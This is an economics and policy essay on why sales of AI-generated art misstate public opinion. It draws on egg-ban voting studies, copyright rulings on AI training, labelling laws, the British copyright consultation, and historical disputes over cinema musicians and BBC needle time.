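Economists distinguish between use value, which people get from consuming something themselves, and non-use value, which doesn't depend on their own consumption. Someone who would pay to preserve a forest she never plans to visit places a non-use value on it. Woolley estimated both for Proposition 12, counting any moral satisfaction shoppers get from buying cage-free eggs themselves as use value. Non-use value is what they would pay to change how farms produce everyone else's eggs.

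Woolley estimated the use value of cage-free eggs from 2018 sales. The typical shopper would pay only about 11 cents more per dozen, roughly a tenth of the actual price difference, so most people bought ordinary eggs.

Woolley then used the votes to estimate total value. About 30 percent of the eggs sold were cage-free or better, and Woolley assumed that everyone who bought them voted yes. Of every 100 voters, the other 70 bought caged eggs, and 33 of them must also have voted yes for the total to reach 63 percent. That is slightly less than half, so the median caged-egg buyer was almost indifferent and must have valued the ban at slightly less than it would cost her. Californians each ate about 25 dozen eggs a year, so at $1 more per dozen, the cost was about $25 a year.

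Woolley's full calculation uses prices and votes from 19,061 precincts and estimates that the ban was worth an average of about $20 per person per year. About $17 of that was non-use value, a benefit to hens or to society that voters couldn't get from their own shopping. If that is right, egg sales didn't reflect most of what the ban was worth to people.

The estimate depends heavily on what voters expected the ban to cost. According to Woolley, the official voter guide warned of a 30 percent price rise, or about $1 per dozen. But the *Los Angeles Times* had cited an industry study that put the cost of going cage-free at one or two cents an egg, or $3 to $6 a year for 300 eggs. If voters believed the lower figure, their votes would imply they valued the ban at only a few dollars.

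Voters do seem to have paid some attention to the price. Woolley found less support for the ban in places where it would cost shoppers more, but only when isolating the price differences that came from how supermarket chains stock their stores. A simpler analysis, which adjusted only for politics, income and other local differences, showed no link between cost and votes.

People voting on AI art would probably know even less about the cost. Eggs have a price on the shelf, but a rule against AI-generated visual effects would spread its cost over cinema tickets, subscriptions and studio profits. A few people in Lusk's survey expected a cage ban to make cage-free eggs cheaper by pushing all farmers to produce them. That is less likely to happen with drawings, because illustrators can't draw much faster when demand rises.

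### A buyer and voter of calendars

The same reasoning applies to art. Suppose Rosa buys one wall calendar a year. A calendar with drawings by a human illustrator costs $3 more than one with AI-generated pictures. She would pay $1 extra for the human drawings, because she enjoys knowing somebody drew them and likes supporting an illustrator. She would also pay $4 a year to preserve illustration as a profession, but buying one calendar can't do that. A proposed law would require every calendar to have human-made pictures, and Rosa believes it would save the profession.

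The table compares her options with buying the AI calendar when there is no law.

| What happens | Extra cost to Rosa | Extra value to Rosa | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, and she buys the AI calendar | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No law, and she buys the human-made calendar | $3 | $1 | −$2 |
| The law applies to everyone | $3 | $5 | $2 |
| The law applies to everyone except her | $0 | $4 | $4 |

Without the law, Rosa buys the AI calendar because the human-made one costs $3 more and is worth only $1 more to her. She votes for the law because it would give her $5 in value for the same $3. Her purchase and her vote follow from the same preferences.

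More generally, suppose human-made work costs *d* more than the AI version. A buyer places a private value of *v* on human-made work and values what the law would achieve at *s*. She buys human-made work if *v* is greater than *d*, and she votes for the law if *v* + *s* is greater than *d*. People whose *d* lies between *v* and *v* + *s* will buy the AI version and vote for the law, as Rosa does.

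Rosa would do best if the law applied to everyone but her. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it. She can free ride when she shops, by buying the AI calendar and hoping that other people support illustrators, but not by voting for the law, because it would make her pay too. If she followed the advice to back up her views by buying human-made calendars, she would pay $3 for $1 of value and the profession would decline anyway.

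Many people like Rosa could produce a large gap between votes and purchases. Suppose that out of 100 calendar buyers, 20 would pay the extra $3 for their own enjoyment, 45 are like Rosa, and 35 don't think human drawings are worth $3 even counting the law's benefits. Human-made calendars would get 20 percent of sales, and the law would get 65 percent of the vote.

Deezer's 2026 survey shows a mild version of this pattern in people's stated preferences. A larger share wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts than wanted to filter them out for themselves. Unlike a personal filter, a chart affects which musicians everyone hears about.

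Rosa's vote could easily change. If human-made calendars cost $6 more, she would vote against the law, because it is worth only $5 to her. She would also vote against it if she thought it would do illustrators little good, and the cookie experiment gives her some reason to worry about that. After the bans, between 22 and 43 percent of the people who had bought cookies bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. If some calendar buyers also bought nothing, illustrators would gain fewer sales than AI calendars lost.

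In Vukina and colleagues' stronger model for eggs, a person's concern grows in proportion to the number of people who buy caged eggs. With a price difference of $1 and a million other buyers, she would support a ban if each of those purchases bothered her by more than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The model therefore implies that almost anyone with any sympathy for hens would vote for a ban, whatever the price. That seems too strong and doesn't fit Woolley's finding that higher costs reduced support.

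Their model correctly predicted that the gap would be wider where cage-free eggs cost more relative to ordinary ones. But a higher price makes shoppers less likely to buy cage-free eggs, which widens the gap whatever people's reasons for voting. So the finding is only weak evidence that voters were thinking about what a ban could achieve for hens.

### Ordinary artists and great ones

Rosa might value the profession because she cares about illustrators' livelihoods, or because her niece wants to be an illustrator. *A note on the threat to art from AI* (Bertram, 2026) gives a reason to value it that applies even to people who care only about great art.

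Bertram argues that AI could lead to fewer great artists even if it can't replace them directly. People value great artists' work partly for the life and struggle behind it, so AI might directly replace only artists who make routine or decorative work, which many people buy for its looks and price, as they buy a rug from IKEA. But in Bertram's view, great artists usually come out of a larger community of working artists, teachers, critics and dealers. Art schools, for example, depend on many students who will never become great artists. If AI takes away ordinary artists' living, the schools may close, and fewer great artists will emerge.

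If Bertram is right, ordinary artists provide a benefit that their customers don't pay for. Someone who buys a decorative print pays only for the print, but the purchase also indirectly supports an art school where a great painter might study in twenty years. Even a selfish art lover would then have a reason to vote for a rule protecting artists whose work she would never buy.

Readers of Bertram's article disagreed about whether great art needs so many paid artists. One, who draws webcomics as a hobby, pointed out that thousands of people make comics, novels and music without expecting to earn anything. Another thought buyers' wish for a personal connection with artists would protect more of them than Bertram expects. A third agreed with Bertram, specifying that the main danger was the loss of apprenticeship, the paid but imperfect work through which beginners learn.

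The argument is stronger for some arts than for others. Few poets have ever lived on sales of their poems, so poetry would probably survive without a market for routine verse. An animator needs years of practice and usually a studio with other trained people, and someone has to pay for both. Bertram offers no evidence on how many ordinary artists a great one needs, so Rosa has a reason to value the profession but can't tell from the argument how much a law would be worth.

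### Products people use but wish nobody had

Rosa likes her AI calendar well enough and objects only to what happens when everyone buys one. In a product market trap, by contrast, people use a product mainly because others do, and would prefer that nobody had it (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

Their experiment with more than 1,000 American college students measured such a trap in dollars. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to give up the app for four weeks if everyone else kept using it. But they would pay an average of $24 for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to leave it for the same period. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave by themselves and would pay $6 for everyone to leave. A researcher who measured only how much users wanted for leaving by themselves would conclude that students were glad to have both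 apps.

Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using an app they wished didn't exist. It is a poor explanation for the spread of AI art among audiences, because someone who avoids AI-generated songs rarely misses anything her friends are talking about. Pressure from rivals is more likely to affect artists and companies. An illustrator may dislike AI and wish that none of her competitors used it, but start using it herself because they now deliver drawings in a day.

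This kind of competitive pressure already affects how people use AI in education. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked 993 American parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child. Parents offered over 60 percent more if 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20 percent did.

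Some of the parents also read about a study in which students who had used AI did almost 20 percent worse on a later test without it. This information raised the share who would prefer that no students be allowed to use AI from 44 to 57 percent, but it had almost no effect on what parents would pay for their own child's subscription.

According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, more than 70 percent of parents who supported a ban but let their children use AI said it would help their children in the short run, even though it might harm them later. Only 20 percent mentioned fear of falling behind. So some of these parents may have been accepting a distant risk for an immediate benefit rather than giving in to pressure from other families.

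Learning about harm to artists might similarly make people more willing to restrict AI art without changing what they buy. But parents have a strong personal reason to keep paying for AI, since their child could lose marks without it, while someone who learns that AI pictures have put illustrators out of work can easily buy a different calendar.

### Votes as a way to take a stand

In a large election, a single vote almost never decides the result. Suppose a law would cost a voter $20 a year more than it is worth to her, and her vote has one chance in a million of deciding whether it passes. On average, voting yes costs her 0.002 cents. If she enjoys taking a stand for artists even slightly, she may vote for a law that would leave her worse off. Political scientists and economists call voting for this kind of satisfaction expressive voting.

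Expressive voters can be sincere, just as football fans want their team to win even though their cheering rarely affects the score. But expressive votes don't show what the voters would give up for the policy. Woolley acknowledges that if Californians voted partly for the satisfaction of voting yes, $17 is an upper limit on the non-use value of the egg ban.

Expressive voting, like the explanation based on benefits to hens, should produce a larger gap in larger groups, and the cookie experiment found the opposite. But a group of fifty is far smaller than a state's electorate, and one member could reasonably expect her vote to matter occasionally.

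Lusk's *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* describes a survey of more than 3,500 people about hypothetical ways of dealing with social problems such as hunger and poor treatment of farm animals. Most respondents preferred a mix of public and private action, but close to 20 percent would vote for a law and not donate their own money. That 20 percent could be expressive voters, or they could be like Rosa and see little point in paying alone.

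People don't always support bans more readily than they avoid products. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish study of genetically modified food, which found no difference between people's wish to avoid such food and their willingness to ban it. This would make sense if the Swedes worried mainly about their own health, because they could protect themselves by reading labels. In the calendar example, their *s* would be close to zero. People who only dislike how AI pictures look are in the same position, since they can avoid the pictures without a law.

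### Why a vote on AI art could turn out differently

We know of no public vote on AI art comparable to California's votes on eggs. Polls suggest that many people would support restrictions, but we can't infer from the egg results how many would vote for a particular rule once they knew how much it would cost.

One reason is that voters may disagree about whether AI art does any harm. Unlike a ban on cages, which directly changes how hens live, a ban on AI pictures helps illustrators only if customers would otherwise have hired them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Goldberg and Lam found that sales of non-AI pictures fell sharply on a stock-image platform, but Makridis found no noticeable fall in pay in American artistic occupations more exposed to AI. Two people who both value illustration at $4 a year could therefore vote differently if only one of them thinks the profession is in danger.

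Voters who agree that artists are losing work may still disagree about whether the law should prevent it. Some will see a confined hen as mistreated but an illustrator with fewer customers as facing ordinary competition. Others will see the competition as unfair because developers trained their systems on illustrators' work without permission. They may prefer a law that requires permission to one that bans AI-generated pictures.

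A ban could also hurt some of the artists it was meant to protect. An illustrator who uses AI to colour her drawings might no longer be able to sell them, depending on how much AI the law allowed. Rosa would then have to decide whether her $4 was meant to keep illustrators in work or to preserve drawing by hand.

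## How law and politics shape what looks like public choice

The law can change whether shoppers buy AI-generated or hand-drawn calendars, even if their attitudes toward AI art stay the same. It affects how cheaply a company can build an image generator, whether a publisher can stop rivals from copying its pictures, and whether shoppers know which calendars are AI-generated. Sales are therefore an unreliable measure of public opinion, though observers tend to treat high sales as acceptance of AI art and low sales as rejection.

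### A test for the influence of law

One way to separate the effects of taste and law is to ask whether the result would change if the law were different and people's tastes stayed the same.

Suppose a shop sells a hand-drawn poster for $20 and an equally attractive AI-generated one for $12, and each of its 100 customers buys one or the other. All of them prefer the hand-drawn poster, but the extra amount they would pay for it varies evenly from zero to $10. The AI poster is $8 cheaper, so the 80 customers who would pay less than $8 extra for the hand-drawn one buy the AI poster. The table shows what happens under two other rules.

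| Rule | Price of AI poster | Customers who buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train for free, and the shop labels its posters | $12 | 80 |
| Developers pay artists, which adds $5 to the price, and the shop labels its posters | $17 | 30 |
| Developers train for free, and the shop doesn't label its posters | $12 | 100 |

In the last row, customers can't tell which poster is hand-drawn, so they buy the cheaper one. Every customer prefers the hand-drawn poster in every row, but a journalist who saw only the sales could report that people love AI art, mostly avoid it, or no longer want human art, depending on the row.

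The stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied kept AI pictures out of searches for brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. Someone who looked only at sales of Starbucks pictures could have concluded that buyers insist on human photographers, even though buyers readily chose AI pictures of other subjects.

A test of whether a rule changed sales of AI art has to compare that rule with one that a court or legislature might really adopt. Every market depends on some law, such as the law against theft, so showing only that the law made a difference adds little. Tastes may also change with the rules, because people can get used to AI pictures where they are cheap. Evidence that a rule changed sales doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

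### Training on copyrighted work in the United States

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. A "transformative" purpose, which means making something new instead of a substitute, favours the user. Purpose and market effect have mattered most in the AI cases, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Generative artificial intelligence*.

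Two California judges ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* calls the largest known copyright payout in American history.

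In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors whose books Meta had used. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive win on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it.

But Chhabria also described how other authors might win. If a company trains a model on romance novels and its customers generate thousands of new romances, a novelist can lose sales even if the new books copy no sentences, because readers divide their money among many more books. Chhabria called this market dilution and, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, thought it could decide such cases. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) reads the ruling as meaning that training is usually not fair use, and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering. Alsup rejected a similar dilution argument, comparing it to a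 complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

If other judges accept Chhabria's theory, strong sales of AI novels could help authors win in court. The developer might then have to pay for its training data, which could raise the price of AI novels and reduce their sales. That drop would not show that readers had turned against AI novels, since their opinions might not have changed.

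On 29 September 2026, an American appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a legal search engine on short summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' competing service. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 of these summaries protected by copyright and rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross had shut down its search engine in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The shutdown is therefore poor evidence of what lawyers thought of the product.

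Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens companies that make generative systems. Jahner (2026) gives reasons for caution in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. Ross's system didn't generate anything, and it competed more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot competes with any one novel. But Westlaw's summaries were less creative than novels, and copyright usually protects creative works more strongly.

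The main cases about music were still undecided in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October the song generator Suno asked a court to pause a lawsuit over more than 60,000 recordings until a judge rules on fair use in an earlier case, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that the judge in a separate case about song lyrics seemed open to part of Anthropic's defence at one hearing. At a later hearing she called its fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

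Public taste plays little part in these arguments about AI training. Ross told the appeals court that allowing AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that letting copyright owners restrict training would endanger everyone's freedom to learn from existing work. A judge could accept or reject either argument regardless of whether most Americans like AI novels.

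### Training rules in Europe, Japan and Britain

European Union law lets developers copy works for "data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, if they can lawfully access the works and the owner has not opted out. German courts have begun to set the limits of this exception. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, the Hamburg courts held that it covers copies made while assembling a training dataset. But in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, won against OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA also won a case against Suno in the summer of 2026.

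Japan's copyright exception doesn't require an opt-out, but it covers only uses whose purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings a work expresses. The UK government notes that it also excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

Britain has no comparable exception, so a company that copies works there to train a commercial model needs a licence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). British customers can still use generators trained without licences, because copyright law applies where the copying happens and the large developers told the government that they train elsewhere, usually in the United States.

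Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tried to close this route by suing Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that importing a model could infringe copyright if the model contained copies of protected works, but found that Stable Diffusion did not contain any. Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. For now, the price a British café owner pays for a generated drawing depends more on American law than British law.

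### How much paying for training data would raise prices

MSI's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of research on image markets, says copyright protection could make AI images more expensive to produce and so reduce how much they crowd out human work. The size of the effect depends on how developers pay.

If a developer paid $1.5 billion once for all its training data and its customers generated 100 billion pictures, the payment would add 1.5 cents to the cost of each picture, too little to persuade many people to buy a hand-drawn poster instead. A $5 royalty on every AI-generated poster sold would persuade many people to switch. So would a right for artists to refuse to have their work used for training, if enough of them used it to make the generator noticeably worse.

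One-off payments are harder on a small developer, which has fewer customers to spread the cost across. A licensing rule could therefore leave a few large companies selling AI pictures at almost the same price as before. Licensing doesn't have to put a generator out of business. Suno, for example, settled with Warner Music Group and can now train on licensed recordings, according to Boisvert's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026).

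### Copyright in what AI produces

American law gives companies a reason to avoid AI-generated work even if their customers would like it. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court agreed that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. If a company generates a picture from a prompt and changes nothing, its competitors can generally copy it.

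Suppose a children's publisher needs a cartoon fox and could save $20,000 by generating it with AI. The fox has a 5 percent chance of becoming popular enough to earn $1 million from toys, but without copyright in a generated fox, the publisher would lose half of that to imitators. Its expected loss is 5 percent of $500,000, or $25,000, which is more than it would save, so it hires an illustrator. If it needed the fox only for a summer sale leaflet, it would have no toy sales to lose and would use AI.

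The children might not care who draws either the characters or the leaflets. If copyright had protected AI output, the publisher would have generated both foxes, even with the children's tastes unchanged, so the difference between the foxes isn't evidence that children insist on human-drawn characters.

The rule may protect less work than this example suggests. The publisher could generate the fox, pay an illustrator $5,000 to rework it creatively, and claim copyright in what she added. Trademark law might also stop other companies from using the fox to sell toys. If trademark law prevented half the imitation, the expected loss would fall to $12,500 and AI would be cheaper again.

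British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988. The UK government found no evidence that this protection is still valuable and proposes to remove it. This is only weak evidence that such protection has little effect on companies' choices, because a company that sells its characters worldwide also has to consider American law.

### Laws on labelling

Most labelling laws leave gaps that matter to shoppers who want to avoid AI art.

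The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It requires a visible or audible disclosure mainly for deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that could pass for genuine. The requirement is lighter for obviously artistic or fictional works. Text needs a disclosure only if it informs the public about matters of public interest and no person or company has taken editorial responsibility for it. A reader in Paris could therefore buy an AI-generated romance without seeing a label. These duties were set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to add the software-detectable marks to output from existing generators.

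China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further. They require visible or audible labels as well as hidden ones on text, pictures, sound and video. Online platforms must check files for hidden labels and tell users what they find. A customer can still ask for a file without a visible label, but must then add one before publishing.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound from generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text. The companies behind these generators must embed hidden marks and let users add a visible label. Legislators postponed the start from January to August 2026, and from 2027 large platforms must show information about a file's origin. New York passed a law in 2025 that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. It would apply to an artificial model in a shampoo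 advertisement, but not to a generated landscape behind her.

Britain does not require AI-generated work to be labelled. In October 2026, the chair of the culture committee wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask what progress the government had made on a labelling taskforce and whether its interim report would still appear that autumn (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

Labels would probably affect sales in some markets more than in others. In the experiments described earlier, pop listeners were willing to pay less for songs they knew were AI-generated, but readers offered almost as much for the end of a story labelled as AI-written. A labelling law might therefore reduce sales of AI-generated pop songs but have little effect on sales of AI-written thrillers.

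Partial labelling also makes sales harder to interpret. Suppose a service offers 100 songs, 40 of them AI-generated, and labels 30 of those 40. If a listener skips every labelled song, 10 of the remaining 70 are AI-generated, so the AI share of what she hears falls from 40 percent to 14 percent. The labels help her avoid AI music, but they may also make her sure that every unlabelled song is human. An observer who makes the same assumption would count her plays of those 10 songs as choices in favour of human singers.

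### The British consultation

In December 2024 the British government asked how copyright law should treat AI training. It set out four options:

- leave the law as it was;
- strengthen copyright so that developers always need a licence;
- let developers train on any work they can lawfully access;
- let them do so unless the copyright owner opts out.

The UK government said it preferred the opt-out. The consultation closed ten weeks later with 11,520 responses, mostly from copyright owners and people in the creative industries. Among those who used the online form, 88 percent wanted licences in all cases, 7 percent wanted no change, 3 percent chose the opt-out and 0.5 percent chose the broad exception, according to the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025). Support for licences was 81 percent when officials included preferences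 from email replies.

Creators and AI companies disliked the opt-out for opposite reasons. Creators expected few artists to manage to opt out, because copies of their work appear all over the internet. Several developers expected so many people to opt out that too little material would be left. OpenAI also worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs every time it trained a model. The UK government admitted that it couldn't predict how many works would remain available.

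Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a well-coordinated campaign by many high-profile copyright owners, who didn't rely on the consultation alone. The House of Lords tried to add copyright provisions to a data bill, which the two chambers then sent back and forth. They finally agreed to require the government to publish a report and an economic assessment, as Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* explains.

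In its March 2026 report, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option under pressure from campaigners, and didn't choose another. Most supporters of stronger copyright were happy with the existing rights and mainly wanted a law requiring developers to disclose their training data, so that artists could enforce those rights. Instead of such a law, the government promised to work on "best practice".

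Little had changed by the end of the year. Phelan had petitioned for a legal duty to disclose training data, and the petition, *Protect creators' rights*, passed the 10,000 signatures needed for an official reply. In August the government answered that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work for the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. In October the committee chair wrote that it was unclear which minister was in charge of the subject.

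### Why a consultation is not a poll

Consultation results can differ widely from public opinion because respondents choose to take part, rather than being selected by a pollster. Suppose a town has 1,000 artists, who all want compulsory licences, and 99,000 other residents, who are evenly split. If one in ten artists responds to a consultation, but only about one in 10,000 other residents does, the town receives 100 responses from artists and about 10 from everyone else. About 105 of the 110 respondents, or 95 percent, would support licences, compared with 50.5 percent of the town.

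Campaigns widen the difference by making it easier to respond. More than 3,000 of the British responses used or built on template letters that organisations and individuals had distributed, and officials recorded each as a separate response. Further copies of a letter give officials no new arguments and no evidence about the views of people who never received the template, though the senders may believe every word.

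Polls suggest that the majority view in the consultation is also the majority view among the public, though by a smaller margin. About two-thirds of the British adults YouGov polled thought AI companies should have to pay creators, compared with the 88 percent who chose licences on the government's form. The questions also differed, since someone can want creators to be paid without wanting each of them to be able to refuse the use of their work.

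A consultation can be useful without being representative, because it collects arguments and practical knowledge. If an illustrator explains why she can't opt out of every website that has copied her drawings, she gives officials a reason to doubt an opt-out policy, and that reason is just as good if nobody else writes in.

### How small groups outweigh large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise better than large ones. Suppose a copyright rule costs each of 28 million households £2 a year and gives 1,000 companies and artists £40,000 each. The households lose £56 million in total and the winners gain £40 million. Yet a person has little reason to spend an afternoon writing to her MP to save £2, while each winner could spend £5,000 on lobbying and still come out well ahead.

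By the same reasoning, AI companies can have the advantage. If a copyright exception saved five developers £20 million each and cost 200,000 artists £600 each, the artists would lose £20 million more than the developers gained. But five companies can coordinate more easily than 200,000 artists, each of whom would be tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Unions and royalty societies exist partly to solve this problem.

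Artists also benefit from having famous advocates, and no one equally famous speaks for café owners who would like cheaper drawings. On 30 November 2026 the British actors' union Equity published a letter asking for a right to object to unauthorised AI replicas. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) lists Judi Dench, Olivia Colman and Stephen Fry among the other signatories. In ALCS's interview *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), the committee chair mentioned Elton John and Paul McCartney as critics of the government's position.

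Groups that campaign together can disagree over money, so a politician who satisfies record companies may do little for musicians. Record companies often say they are defending artists when they sue AI developers. But in 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from the labels' settlements with AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). During the British consultation, the Creators' Rights Alliance warned that few licensing deals benefit individual creators.

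Organised influence doesn't always distort public choice. Polls give someone who has never thought about copyright the same weight as an illustrator whose living depends on it, and there is a case for giving the illustrator more. But how hard people lobby is a poor measure of how much they have at stake. In the £2 example, households stayed silent because each lost only a little, although together they lost more than the winners gained.

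### Why inaction isn't consent

Voters may want change even when a legislature does nothing as AI art spreads, because they may disagree about which change to make. Suppose 40 out of 100 voters want artists to have the right to refuse AI training, 35 want developers to pay a fee without needing permission, and 25 want no change. If supporters of each reform prefer no change to the other reform, the right to refuse loses by 60 votes to 40 and the fee loses by 65 to 35, so the law stays the same even though 75 voters want to change it.

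Legislators may also be waiting for evidence or a court ruling. The British government gave both as reasons for waiting, and its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option because the evidence was changing so fast.

Legislative inaction also has different effects in different countries. In Britain it keeps a law that requires a licence for commercial AI training, while in the United States it leaves judges to decide case by case whether training is fair use. If both legislatures did nothing for ten years, that wouldn't be good evidence that Britons want licences and Americans don't.

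### Considered judgement or overruled consumers

Supporters of restrictions can argue that a law sometimes reflects what people want better than sales do. A law can protect a profession or get artists paid for training data, which a shopper can't do by choosing one calendar over another. Most people polled want developers to ask permission or pay. On this view, if an AI picture sells well because nobody paid the artists whose work was used to train the model, its sales depend partly on a rule that most people reject.

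Opponents can reply that a restriction also limits people who are happy with AI art. The buyers in Goldberg and Lam's study got more variety and bought more pictures, and Waikar reports that the researchers didn't think their findings supported a ban. The café owner's wishes count too, and if a rule doubles the price of a generated picture, the owner may go without one, which helps no illustrator. Opponents can add that the loudest supporters of such rules are often the people who would receive the licence fees.

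Whether a rule reflects a considered public view depends partly on whether people with nothing to gain still support it once they know its drawbacks. ARIA's Australian poll came close to testing this. Most people supported the permission requirement even though the question mentioned that some companies might train their models elsewhere. But losing a data centre would have little direct effect on most people. Respondents weren't told how much more they might pay for a film, a game or a birthday card, and the British government hasn't estimated that either.

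## How unions, platforms and charts decide what audiences are offered

A company or a union can change what people watch and hear without a change in the law. If a music service leaves AI songs out of its recommendations, fewer people will hear them, and someone who sees only the stream counts may conclude that listeners dislike AI songs. Two twentieth-century disputes about recorded music show how such numbers can mislead.

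### American cinemas and the robot advertisements

In 1926 about 22,000 musicians accompanied silent films in American cinemas, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953). That year Warner Brothers introduced films with synchronised recorded music. A 15-piece orchestra cost a cinema about $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000, or about 17 weeks of the orchestra's wages. Sound equipment had been installed in 2,000 cinemas by 1929.

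The American Federation of Musicians, the players' union, appealed to the public with advertisements against "canned music" in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Time's *Weber v. Robots* described one of the first, which showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled. The 1930 advertisements quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* carried a coupon for readers to sign and post to join the Music Defense League, which demanded live music in theatres. More than three million coupons came back, though signing one carried no obligation.

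Most of the jobs disappeared anyway. The union counted 19,250 cinema and theatre musicians in 1928–29 and 13,860 a year later, according to International Musician's *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930). Leiter puts the number at around 5,000 in the years that followed. Meanwhile, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro's *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010). Attendance estimates from the period are rough, however, and the union's president, Joseph Weber, gave a figure of only 16 million in 1931.

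The people who signed could have meant it even though attendance grew. If weekly attendance was 90 million, three million people buying one ticket a week accounted for only about 3 percent of it, and attendance would still have grown enormously without them. Signers who kept going may have wanted to hear the actors talk, and they couldn't buy the dialogue without the recorded music.

Audiences also had little choice of cinema. In *President Weber's Annual Report* (Weber, 1931), the union's president told members that the five leading theatre companies had agreed not to hire more musicians than they thought they needed. If one company couldn't reach a deal with a local union, the others wouldn't make one either. A customer who wanted an orchestra might have found no rival cinema that still had one.

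For a while, contracts had the opposite effect. Many theatres had hired their orchestras for a season or longer and had to keep paying them after installing sound equipment. Weber reports that theatres paid between $200 and $46,000 to end such contracts early, and that many musicians drew wages for playing little or nothing. Some theatres had them play for 90 seconds between shows. The fact that theatres still employed musicians in 1929 is therefore poor evidence that audiences insisted on live music.

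None of this proves that audiences would have paid to keep the orchestras. Weber had good reason to exaggerate public support, yet he thought a boycott "would have fallen flat". The union's New York branch called for one in 1936 and gave up the following July without bringing the orchestras back. Leiter writes that the public generally didn't protest when orchestras lost their jobs, but also that five of the six people questioned by a New York newspaper wanted the orchestras back. Many people probably preferred live music, but not strongly enough to stop going to the cinema.

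### Needle time on British radio

From the 1930s to 1988, a private agreement limited how many hours of records the BBC could play each week. This limit, known as needle time, kept more live music on the air than many listeners wanted.

*Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) traces the system to a 1933 court ruling that let record companies charge for the public use of their recordings. The companies formed a licensing body, Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL), which sold the BBC a limited number of hours of recorded music because it feared that radio play would reduce record sales. The Musicians' Union didn't sign these licences, but it wanted to protect live players' jobs, and PPL worried that the union would call a recording strike.

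Negotiators set limits on how many hours of records the BBC's national radio stations could play each week. The limit was 22 hours from 1952, 75 from 1964 and 162 by the mid-1980s. In 1946, PPL had promised the union that it would gradually reduce the hours, and the Home Service's allowance then fell from 30 hours a week in 1947 to 22 in 1949. In 1964 the union accepted an extra 47 hours, and the BBC agreed to set up a training orchestra for young musicians.

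Many listeners wanted more records than that. From 1964, unlicensed "pirate" stations on ships often played pop records around the clock. When the BBC launched Radio 1 in 1967 to replace them, it got only seven more hours of needle time a week, so BBC dance orchestras performed live versions of the hits and presenters filled time by talking, which annoyed some listeners. That December, a BBC director wrote that the audience's demand for records was "almost unbounded". The amount of live music on Radio 1 was therefore a poor measure of what British pop fans wanted to hear.

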